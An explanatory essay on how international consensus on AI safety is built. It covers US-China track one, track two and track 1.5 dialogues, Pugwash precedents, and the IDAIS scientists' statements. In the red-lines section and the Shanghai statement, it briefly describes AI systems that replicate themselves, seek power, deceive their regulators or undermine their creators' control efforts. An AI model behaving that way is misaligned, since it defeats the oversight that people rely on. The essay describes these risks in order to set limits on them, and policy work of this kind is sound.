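# How international consensus on AI safety and reliability is built, and what it has led to

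## Who takes part in these talks, and what counts as a commitment

International consensus on AI safety and reliability consists of the findings, principles and promises that people in different countries share. Governments, scientists, companies, think tanks and retired officials build it together. They focus mostly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on dangers that cross borders. These dangers include hacking, biological weapons, the use of AI in military command, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

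The United States and China carry more weight in these talks than other countries. The United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to the first report of a United Nations scientific panel, as summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A rule that left out either country would miss much of the technology, but the two governments distrust each other.

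Many governments want the talks to lead to capacity-building, meaning help with skills and infrastructure. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

### The three tracks

Diplomats classify talks by the capacity in which people speak. Track one talks are official talks between governments. The United States Institute of Peace's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* quotes the institute's glossary, which describes them as "formal discussions typically involving high-level political and military leaders". The United States and China held their first track one meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to it the previous November.

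Track two means unofficial talks between people with expertise or influence who do not speak for their governments. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term in 1981. While the officials were meeting in Geneva, American and Chinese experts gathered in Thailand to work on standards for testing military AI. DefenseScoop previewed the meeting in *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One of the Americans was Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. His team met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to meet them again afterwards, but nothing he agreed to in Thailand could bind the Pentagon.

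Track 1.5 talks lie in between. They are unofficial, but some serving officials take part in a private capacity. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) uses a looser definition, which requires only that some government officials be involved. The term is also used loosely in practice. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026) reported that about 40 people met in Beijing on 25 August 2026 for what the hosts called the third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue, with cooperation in AI on the agenda. The hosts were the Asia Society, an American non-profit, and the Chinese Communist Party's International Department. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026) says the participants included officials from Chinese departments and local governments, while the Americans came from "strategic and business circles". The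 head of the International Department gave a speech that is hard to see as private, so the label alone is a poor guide to whom each participant represented.

Larger gatherings do not fit neatly into the three tracks. A multilateral process is a negotiation or forum of many states, inside or outside the UN, but non-governmental participants now often attend too. All 193 UN member states had a seat at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, alongside companies, academics and civil society. A month earlier, France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. Executives at such meetings can make commitments for their companies but not for a state.

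### Scientific consensus and the consensus rule

The word "consensus" causes confusion because people use it for different things. Scientific consensus is broad agreement among experts on what the evidence shows, with disagreements recorded, and it can exist despite a few dissenters. The consensus rule is a procedure under which a text passes only if no participating state objects. When the UN General Assembly adopted a text on the information society "by consensus" on 17 December 2025, that meant no delegation had objected, though some may have disliked parts of it. The procedure had no bearing on what researchers think.

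"Consensus" is also used more loosely. In October 2025 a group of former officials and experts from the two countries met in Beijing and produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). No government was a party to it, although "consensus agreement" sounds governmental. Chinese official language uses the word in another sense. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi speaks of the need to implement "the consensus reached by the two heads of state", meaning whatever he and President Donald Trump had settled between them.

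### Safety and reliability

In international texts, safety is mostly about avoiding serious harm, while reliability means that a system does what it is meant to do under stated conditions. A system can have one without the other. For example, a model that gives accurate, dependable help to anyone who wants to grow a dangerous virus is reliable but unsafe. A translation app that garbles every tenth sentence is unreliable, but most tourists could use it without coming to harm.

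With weapons, reliability and safety overlap because a malfunction can kill people. Participants in the track two series that met in Thailand had earlier acted out a scenario in which an algorithm's error caused one country's weapon to hit a plane and kill the other country's pilot. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop that, with relations so tense, nobody would believe it was an accident. The same official recalled a session on acceptable error rates in which a Chinese official, who may have been joking, proposed something like a "75% safety level". The Americans were appalled because they took this to mean a 25% risk of an accident.

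Official texts often mention safety or reliability but not both. In Xinhua's account of the leaders' meeting of 19 November 2026, Xi urged both countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and to keep it under human control, but the account does not mention reliability. One of the four themes of the UN's Global Dialogue was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", and none of the four titles contains the word "reliability". The UN's scientific panel divided its findings into seven domains, including "management, governance, and reliability", but safety appears in the headings only in connection with children.

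A document can leave out the word "safety" or "reliability" and still address the subject. "Trustworthy" arguably includes reliability, and an assessment can discuss safety at length under another heading. But the wording affects what others can later ask of a government. A state that has agreed to guard against safety risks has not agreed to show that its systems perform as specified. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* recommends separate venues for the two. Governments would talk to each other about testing models for dangerous capabilities, and "reliability, robustness and adversarial testing" would go to discussions of technical standards that include companies.

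### Five levels of outcome

Talks about AI produce many kinds of documents, and a document's title is a poor guide to how binding it is. It is better to sort outcomes by what an outsider would need to see to tell whether the parties did what they agreed to do.

| Level | What it is | What would show that the parties have reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared finding | Experts or governments from different countries agree on what the evidence shows | One published text, with named authors from the countries concerned and a record of where they disagree |
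| 2. Declared principle | States or companies express a shared view of what should or should not happen | The same wording in a joint text, or matching public accounts from every party |
| 3. Voluntary commitment | A company or state promises to do something specific, with no legal penalty for breaking the promise | A named party, a specific act, and that party's own public acceptance |
| 4. Operational commitment | The promise sets a concrete task, such as a test, a report or a contact point | Someone responsible for the task, a deadline or trigger, and a trace that outsiders can look for |
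| 5. Binding commitment | A treaty in force or a domestic law creates an obligation | The legal text, the date from which it applies, and the parties it binds |

The order reflects how firmly others can hold someone to the outcome, not importance, since a good finding may change more than a narrow law. Levels two to four are roughly what lawyers call soft law, meaning rules or principles that states or firms accept but no court can enforce.

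The UN panel's report of July 2026 presents the shared findings of its 40 members, who come from all five UN regions. Among other things, they found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, kept the report to findings because they thought policy recommendations would politicise the evidence.

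Only someone with the authority to speak for a state can declare its principles. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, the text of the first AI safety summit, in November 2023. A year later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), credits that agreement to years of quiet track two dialogues. The experts in those dialogues probably wrote the same sentence themselves, but it became a principle of the two states only when the presidents adopted it.

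The second and third levels are easy to confuse. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order with a framework under which AI developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. A company makes a voluntary commitment only when it joins the framework. Outsiders would struggle to check that commitment because, as Tanner and colleagues point out, the framework states no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying which models it covers.

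The same government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is not called an AI safety institute, but it does the work of one, which is to test advanced models and study their risks for the state. In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. These agreements come close to the fourth level because the tester and the task are both known. They would reach it fully if the public could see that each test had taken place.

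A single announcement can also contain outcomes of different strength. In September 2026 the White House published a fact sheet about a new US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The dialogue was to meet by November, a deadline anybody could check. The channel was only partly an operational commitment. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

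At the fifth level, what matters is the date a commitment takes effect. The transparency rules of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU had just postponed the same law's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Lingua Sinica observed that no major Western economy joined. Signing alone does not bind those countries, since that depends on when the agreement enters into force.

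### A test case: an understanding that one side describes

Some outcomes are announced without a written agreement. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese readout, the government's own published account of the meeting, includes only a general remark by Xi about safety risks and human control. A longer version in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump proposed cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, but it doesn't mention military use.

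The understanding does not meet the criteria for the top two levels. Bessent named no document, deadline or responsible body, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. A voluntary commitment requires a specific act, and Bessent described the act in two ways in one interview, as humans in "any military decisions" and as no autonomy for "major military actions". The first is much broader. Neither Chinese account records China accepting either version.

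The remaining case is the declared principle, which counts as a commitment if both parties' accounts of it match. Both accounts include the broad idea that people should stay in control of AI, but in the Chinese version this is something Xi urged rather than something the two leaders agreed on. So far, only one party has reported the military rule.

An omission from a readout is weak evidence of disagreement, though. After the leaders' May 2026 summit in Beijing, the American think tank CFR noted that the White House fact sheet mentioned rare earths and China's main readout did not. Beijing may accept the military rule but prefer not to publish it. It is sensible to give an outcome the highest level that every party's own public statements support, and to record separately anything only one party adds. If China stated the military rule in Bessent's terms, that would be enough to raise its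 level.

### Main events, 2019 to December 2026

- **May 2019:** The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopts principles on AI.
- **By 2019:** American and Chinese experts are meeting in a track two dialogue on AI and national security, the subject of Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).
- **November 2021:** UNESCO's member states adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI.
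- **February 2023:** The Netherlands hosts the first summit on responsible AI in the military domain.
- **October 2023:** Scientists hold the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.
- **October 2023:** The G7 publishes a code of conduct for AI developers under its Hiroshima process.
- **November 2023:** Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
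- **November 2023:** Biden and Xi agree to hold official talks on AI.
- **March 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **May 2024:** American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for their first official dialogue on AI.
- **May 2024:** AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit.
- **August 2024:** The EU's AI Act enters into force.
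- **September 2024:** The Council of Europe opens its convention on AI for signature.
- **September 2024:** UN member states adopt the Global Digital Compact.
- **November 2024:** Biden and Xi agree on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- **January 2025:** An international group of experts publishes the first International AI Safety Report.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the AI Action Summit.
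- **July 2025:** China's premier, Li Qiang, proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- **August 2025:** The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agree to start official talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).
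- **June 2026:** Trump signs the executive order on voluntary access to frontier models.
- **July 2026:** The UN panel presents its first report, and the Global Dialogue holds its first session.
- **July 2026:** Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- **August 2026:** The transparency rules of the EU's AI Act take effect.
- **September 2026:** American and Chinese teams discuss AI during trade consultations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported.
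- **September 2026:** The White House announces a US-China dialogue on AI and an incident channel.
- **November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen; Bessent reports an understanding on human involvement in military decisions.
- **December 2026:** Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-month, at the G20 summit in Miami.

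## How unofficial dialogue is meant to influence governments

Jack Shanahan thinks years of quiet track two talks led to the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. This assumes that ideas from private meetings can influence a government's position. In *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (Global Brief, 2015), Peter Jones of the University of Ottawa, a former official who runs such meetings, explains how this can happen. He thinks it may have been a mistake to call track two "diplomacy", because the word makes it sound like official negotiation.

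### From a private meeting to an official position

The organiser, whom practitioners call the third party, first chooses the participants. They need to be people whom officials take seriously but who are free to depart from official policy, so many have recently retired from senior posts. In 2011 George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat in on a dialogue about nuclear weapons that Jones runs between Indians and Pakistanis. In *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz remembers the discussions as tough, "even brutal at times", and says the participants seemed eager to explore ideas they could not have discussed in office.

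Practitioners call the main difficulty at this stage the autonomy dilemma. Well-connected participants can get an idea heard, but they tend to think like the officials they used to be. Outsiders may think more freely, but officials neither know nor trust them. Jones has no easy answer, but advises organisers to keep checking that the discussion has not become an exchange of official positions.

The Chatham House rule on confidentiality lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. A retired general can then try out a concession without being publicly linked to it. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that the rule protects proposals as well as people, since an idea cannot become controversial because of who thought of it.

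The participants then work on a problem together, usually in a format that Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, calls a problem-solving workshop. The third party treats everyone as equal, however unequal their countries are, and steers them away from defending positions and towards the causes of the dispute. In one dialogue, for example, each group believed that its own side's politics were messy and the other side's orderly, so each was waiting for the other to move first. Jones broke the deadlock by pointing this out. A smaller group with a shared profession can also help. Jones's example is a working group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who have more in common with each other than with most of their compatriots.

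If the dialogue goes well, the group drafts a proposal that neither government could have made first. A government that proposes a compromise has already conceded something, whereas both governments can disown a paper by private citizens. Influential Israelis and Palestinians first made contact in track two meetings, while Israeli law forbade citizens to meet members of the Palestine Liberation Organization. The Oslo peace process grew out of one such dialogue.

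Finally, somebody has to carry the idea to officials, which Jones calls transfer. Shanahan's team did this when it arranged to meet the Pentagon after the talks in Thailand. Officials are often wary of outside ideas, and a proposal has the best chance when a government is already looking for a new approach. Sometimes participants in unofficial talks later become negotiators themselves. Several negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, on both sides, had previously taken part in track two meetings on the subject. Jones doubts those meetings caused the deal, but he is sure they made the negotiators familiar with each other's concerns. Some groups also address governments publicly, as the International Dialogues on AI Safety do with their joint statements.

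### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a more general theory of why governments adopt experts' ideas. It concerns "epistemic communities", the subject of a 1992 special issue of the journal *International Organization* introduced by Peter Haas. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), an article in that issue, defines an epistemic community as a network of people with a recognised claim to knowledge that matters for policy. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want adopted. By this definition, a lobby whose members shared only a goal would not qualify, nor would an academic discipline with no common policy.

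Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control. Leaders had no experience of a war between nuclear powers, so their expectations came from experts' theories and models. An American community of experts developed the idea that rivals could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. The US government chose this idea as its basis for negotiation, and it spread to the Soviet Union. The two countries wrote it into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. The community had several factions, which suggests that experts can have influence without agreeing on everything.

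The theory makes testable predictions. Experts should matter most when leaders face a danger they cannot learn about from experience. An idea should appear among experts before it appears in official positions, and the other country should adopt the reasoning as well as the conclusion. The main rival theory, structural realism, explains agreements by the distribution of power between states. It predicts that governments would sign when that distribution made an agreement worthwhile, regardless of who had been talking to whom.

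Adler's version also predicts that experts have to win over their own government first. International meetings then help spread an idea that already has a powerful sponsor. Arms control ideas reached the US government partly through experts' careers. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) lists the participants in an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960, including Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner, who all later advised presidents from inside the White House. If Adler is right, a joint statement by American and Chinese AI scientists will achieve little until one of the two governments takes it up.

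### The Pugwash conferences

Advocates of track two most often cite the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 eleven prominent scientists, including Albert Einstein, called on their colleagues to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The historians Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe methods very similar to those Jones recommends. A small committee chose the participants, who circulated papers in advance and met under the Chatham House rule. The organisers set aside small rooms for private conversations and arranged banquets, picnics and walks on the beach.

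Pugwash's leaders liked to say that scientists could put their national loyalties aside. Kraft and Sachse call this a useful myth. Participants sided with their own bloc at every meeting, especially during crises, but the belief in a community of scientists may have helped keep them coming back.

Participants from East and West had different access to power. The Soviet state chose its own delegates, briefed them beforehand and questioned them afterwards, and the senior ones had direct links to the Kremlin. Western scientists could criticise their governments freely, but those governments often regarded them as naive or worse. Ideas could therefore reach the leadership more easily in Moscow than in Washington. Western governments took more interest after a 1960 conference in Moscow, and people close to them, such as Kissinger and Wiesner, began to attend.

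### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

Documents on the test ban show that an idea from Pugwash reached both leaders. The two governments could not agree on how to tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, or on whether foreign inspectors should visit suspicious sites. In 1962 scientists at a Pugwash meeting proposed "black boxes", sealed seismic stations that would work without staff. In *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy wrote that he was "inclined to agree with you" that the recent conference had produced interesting suggestions, so the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had evidently brought them up first. Khrushchev had mentioned two or three stations in the areas with the most earthquakes, which Kennedy's scientists thought was far too few.

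The idea then entered the official talks. According to a note published with Kennedy's later letters, Khrushchev agreed on 7 January 1963 to move two of the proposed stations to suit the Americans, but the two sides still disagreed about inspections. The State Department's *January 1963*, a list of diplomatic documents, includes the record of a meeting between American and Soviet officials on 16 January, with American comments on automatic stations attached.

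However, the treaty that the two countries and Britain signed that August banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as Physics Today's *The first nuclear test ban treaty* (2009) explains. It still allowed underground tests, so it did not need the black boxes. The negotiators reached agreement by leaving out the problem that the scientists had tried to solve. The proposal may have helped to keep the talks alive, but Pugwash's admirers usually claim much more than that.

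Later accounts tend to omit this. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) credits the black box to American and Russian scientists, although Kennedy had singled out two Britons, Edward Bullard and William Penney. It also says that the meeting influenced the treaty, but doesn't mention that underground tests remained legal. Other events influenced the treaty too. Khrushchev wrote in December 1962 that the end of the Cuban missile crisis had made a test ban possible. Kraft and Sachse cite research on another unofficial channel, the American editor Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until the treaty was signed.

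### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972

Anti-ballistic missiles are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. The treaty limited each side to two sites, later one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The case for the treaty is counterintuitive because it involves giving up a defence. American scientists argued that if one side built a shield, the other would build more warheads to overwhelm it. They also thought a shield would make a crisis more dangerous, since it would work best for a side that had attacked first and weakened the enemy's forces.

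Pugwash may have brought this argument to the Soviet leadership. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms control physics the new Soviet connection*, reports that in 1964 American scientists presented it to senior Soviet colleagues, including the physicist Lev Artsimovich, and that this contributed to the treaty. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, has assembled the fullest evidence for this view. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks each step of his account.

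The evidence that Soviet scientists changed their minds is strong. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was, by most accounts, deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after some informal meetings, he was more sympathetic, according to two Americans who had met him before and after. He had few other ways to hear the case from people he trusted. But the case study found no sign that the dialogue produced new ideas. The Americans had worked out their argument beforehand, as Adler's theory would predict.

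The evidence that the scientists influenced the Soviet leaders is much weaker. Some of the scientists had access to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, but almost no record survives of what they told him. Soviet officials did start to use the American reasoning, but perhaps only to make negotiation easier, and they were also hearing it directly from American officials. The leaders may also have concluded that the missiles would never work, in which case they lost little by giving them up. The case study rates this explanation and Evangelista's as about equally likely, but still calls the treaty a "big win" for track two. A reader commented that these two judgments are in tension, and I think that's right.

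With even odds, the evidence supports a possible win and no more.

Participants made larger claims. Evangelista quotes a September 1972 memo from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, which credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements, including the test ban and the ABM Treaty. Millionshchikov was writing in the year of the ABM Treaty, when events were still recent, but he was reporting to the Soviet Academy of Sciences on his own movement's results and may have had reason to overstate them. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a letter that a group of Soviet scientists sent to American colleagues years later, with a similar recollection. The letter supports the claim that American physicists persuaded senior Soviet ones, though it places this in the late 1960s rather than 1964.

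Scholars still disagree about how much this dialogue mattered. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) attributes the ABM Treaty's success to its appeal to people who variously wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side. Evangelista himself lists other causes of cooperation, such as the rough equality of the two arsenals and the cost of the arms race to the Soviet Union. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, finds a strong case for Pugwash's influence on both treaties, though the case rests largely on testimony from people involved in the negotiations.

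Confidentiality let Pugwash participants speak freely, but it also means that better evidence of what they achieved may never turn up. Pugwash's leaders preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the private nature of the conferences among the main obstacles to research.

### The risks of AI dialogues and the organisers' answers

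The IAPS guide applies these lessons to meetings about catastrophic risks from AI, mainly between technical experts from American and Chinese institutions. Guest and colleagues hope that such meetings will spread understanding of the risks and help prepare for official cooperation. A published summary could also show each country that experts in the other are worried. Otherwise, each might delay safety measures because it expects the other not to reciprocate.

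Their advice includes meeting on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, writing glossaries of technical terms in both languages, and bringing back some of the same people each time so that trust can build. The evidence for this advice is fairly thin. It comes from a few past events, handbooks mostly about violent conflicts, and the authors' own experience, which they describe as limited.

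Experts who meet to discuss safety risk teaching each other how to build more powerful systems. Guest and Williams give the example of training a model on human feedback, which makes it easier to control but also more useful, including to a rival's army. Participants might also reveal how advanced their country's systems are, or where those systems are vulnerable. To reduce these risks, organisers ban technical details that would advance capabilities, choose people who will respect the ban, and if necessary leave out researchers working at the frontier. Guest and Williams recommend safer topics, such as how to run outside audits or detect when a system is behaving abnormally.

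Guest and colleagues add that the extra risk is small, because researchers who want to share an insight can already publish it. That argument is weaker for companies that keep their best methods secret, since a private conversation could reveal something unpublished.

Guest and colleagues have also repeatedly seen warnings about powerful AI systems make people keener to build them. They advise facilitators to keep to safety and spend little time on military uses, where people tend to think in terms of winning and losing. This advice would not suit every dialogue. The Tsinghua–Brookings talks, for example, are about national security and would have little to discuss if they avoided military uses.

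Partisanship damaged Pugwash. Its first sponsor, the businessman Cyrus Eaton, was friendly with Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anti-communists a reason to attack the conferences. The scientists eventually refused his money and struggled to replace it. In 1963 the American group estimated that it needed $50,000 a year, but its income for 1964 was $21,000. Organisers of AI dialogues can look for funders without strong political ties and invite both hawks and doves. They can also invite people from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a private deal between Americans and Chinese. But this can create a new imbalance, because most other countries with many AI experts are American allies.

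Officials may object even to a balanced meeting if it seems to be making foreign policy. As secretary of state, Shultz more than once had his department tell a foreign government that the United States was not involved in a track two initiative, because he feared that such talks would confuse others about the American position. After leaving office, he came to think that good track two complements official diplomacy by doing what officials cannot. To address officials' concerns, the guide advises facilitators to keep the discussion to AI and to make clear that participants speak only for themselves.

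The remaining risk is that the participants get on well but nobody with power listens to them. Guest and colleagues recommend choosing people with good connections to the institutions the dialogue is meant to influence. They also want participants to be frank about how little influence they may have, so that nobody feels betrayed when a company or ministry does the opposite of what its employee said. They expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, as Soviet scientists did, and therefore to be less able to speak freely.

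It is unclear whether those ties would work as well in China as they did in the Soviet Union. Evangelista asks whether scientists have the same privileged access to China's leaders, and whether the leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. He also notes that Americans and Chinese have far more contact with each other than Americans and Soviets did, so a meeting of scientists is less special than it was in 1957.

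## Scientists' joint statements and the idea of a red line

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the closest equivalent in AI to the Pugwash conferences, a comparison Gardels makes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Scientists from China and the West meet for a few days, agree on a text about extreme risks, and take it to officials. The group has published a statement after each of its five meetings, so outsiders can follow how its demands have changed.

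### How the dialogues work

Four computer scientists convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who work in North America, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who work in China. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum runs the series, usually with a local partner. It takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

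Later meetings lasted between two and four days. In Beijing, in March 2024, the participants discussed technical research and possible regulation on the first day and ended with a joint statement. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. The scientists who met in Venice that September also took their text to policymakers the day after discussing it. The timetable therefore includes what Jones calls transfer. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", which is encouraging but is not a commitment.

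About 20 people signed the Oxford statement, and just over 30 signed each of the Venice and 2025 Shanghai statements. Most are academics, but the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* also include company staff. Zhipu AI's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. A few signatories work for state bodies, such as Singapore's media and technology regulator, so the dialogues are not purely track two. Several of the Safe AI Forum's own employees have also signed.

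These texts do not amount to a scientific consensus. Their signatories chose to attend a meeting about extreme risks, and the Oxford and Beijing statements contain no dissenting views. The texts are better evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on a policy than that their whole field agrees on it.

### What the meetings asked for

IDAIS (2023), the Oxford statement, recommends that governments register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and require independent audits. It also recommends "clear red lines", but does not say what they should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut it down at once, along with all its copies.

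The Beijing meeting produced a list of red lines, discussed below, and proposed a way to enforce them. Countries would write their own rules to meet a global standard, an international audit would check those rules, and companies from countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets.

In Venice the scientists turned to the institutions this would need. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals:

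- Emergency preparedness. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities and see that states adopt a minimum set of measures, such as model registration and "tripwires" that trigger a response. Experts and authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans.
- A safety assurance framework. Developers would have to show their national authorities that a system will not cross red lines. For the most capable models, they would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument that the design keeps the probability of harm low. States could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release.
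- Independent verification research. New funds would pay for ways to check a developer's test results, or another state's claims, without exposing private information. Possible methods include outside audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips.

The funds would eventually grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. The Oxford and Beijing signatories had already asked developers to spend the same share of their own research budgets on safety.

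By July 2025, when the group met in Shanghai, the tone had changed. Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future danger. Now the signatories wrote that some existing systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for safety assurance from developers, "global verifiable red lines" with an international body to coordinate standards, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* noted that much of this repeated earlier statements, but saw a heightened sense of urgency. (Concordia's chief executive was one of the signatories.)

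The fifth and most recent meeting took place in London on 17–19 April 2026. According to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the participants drafted and signed the declaration within the three days. The declaration is mainly about misuse. The signatories expected criminals and other non-state groups with few resources to have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and thought biological misuse was "not far behind".

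Their requests were more specific than before. They wanted governments and developers to set cyber capability thresholds above which a model must be tested and its release may have to be delayed, and to write these thresholds into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), does not contain the phrase "red line".

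### The Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five, and describes the list as incomplete:

- Autonomous replication or improvement. Systems must not be capable of copying or upgrading themselves unless people explicitly approve and also help. Building a new system that is as capable or more so counts too.
- Power-seeking. No system should take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence".
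- Assisting weapon development. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception. No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

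As worded, three of the lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, concern what a system is *able* to do, so a system could cross them without misbehaving. The line on power-seeking concerns what a system does, and the line on weapons concerns how much it helps other people develop them.

The replication line is especially strict because it requires human assistance as well as approval. A system that could build its own successor unaided would cross it even with its owner's permission. Whether a system can copy itself also depends on its surroundings. The same model might do so easily with access to its own files and a rented server, but be unable to on a well-secured machine.

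All the red lines except the one on replication also depend on a judgement of degree, expressed in words such as "unduly", "substantially", "serious" and "consistently".

### Red lines, thresholds and bans on a use

A red line is a behaviour or use of AI that the parties say must never occur, whatever the benefits or safeguards. Somebody with authority has to accept it, so the Beijing lines are only proposals until governments or companies accept them.

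The campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a public appeal to governments, uses a similar definition, and so does the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). Both definitions cover harmful uses of AI by people as well as harmful behaviour by AI systems.

A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which someone must act, though not necessarily by stopping. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that some thresholds may trigger only stronger risk management. Most thresholds in companies' safety frameworks also work this way. The Venice signatories wanted "early-warning thresholds" set below the red lines, so that a model approaching a line would face stricter checks before reaching it.

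A ban on a use restricts people, as a law against using AI to design a pathogen would. A rule that a model must have extra safeguards once it beats expert virologists on a test is a threshold. A rule that no model may ever give substantial help with a biological weapon is a red line on behaviour, and a developer could break it before any terrorist had used the model.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the rules in those jurisdictions mostly concern uses, whereas the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but can only punish a forbidden use after somebody has attempted it. Countries that want to adopt the Beijing red lines would therefore need a new kind of law, as well as additions to their existing lists of forbidden uses.

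### A hard case: a model that deceives its testers

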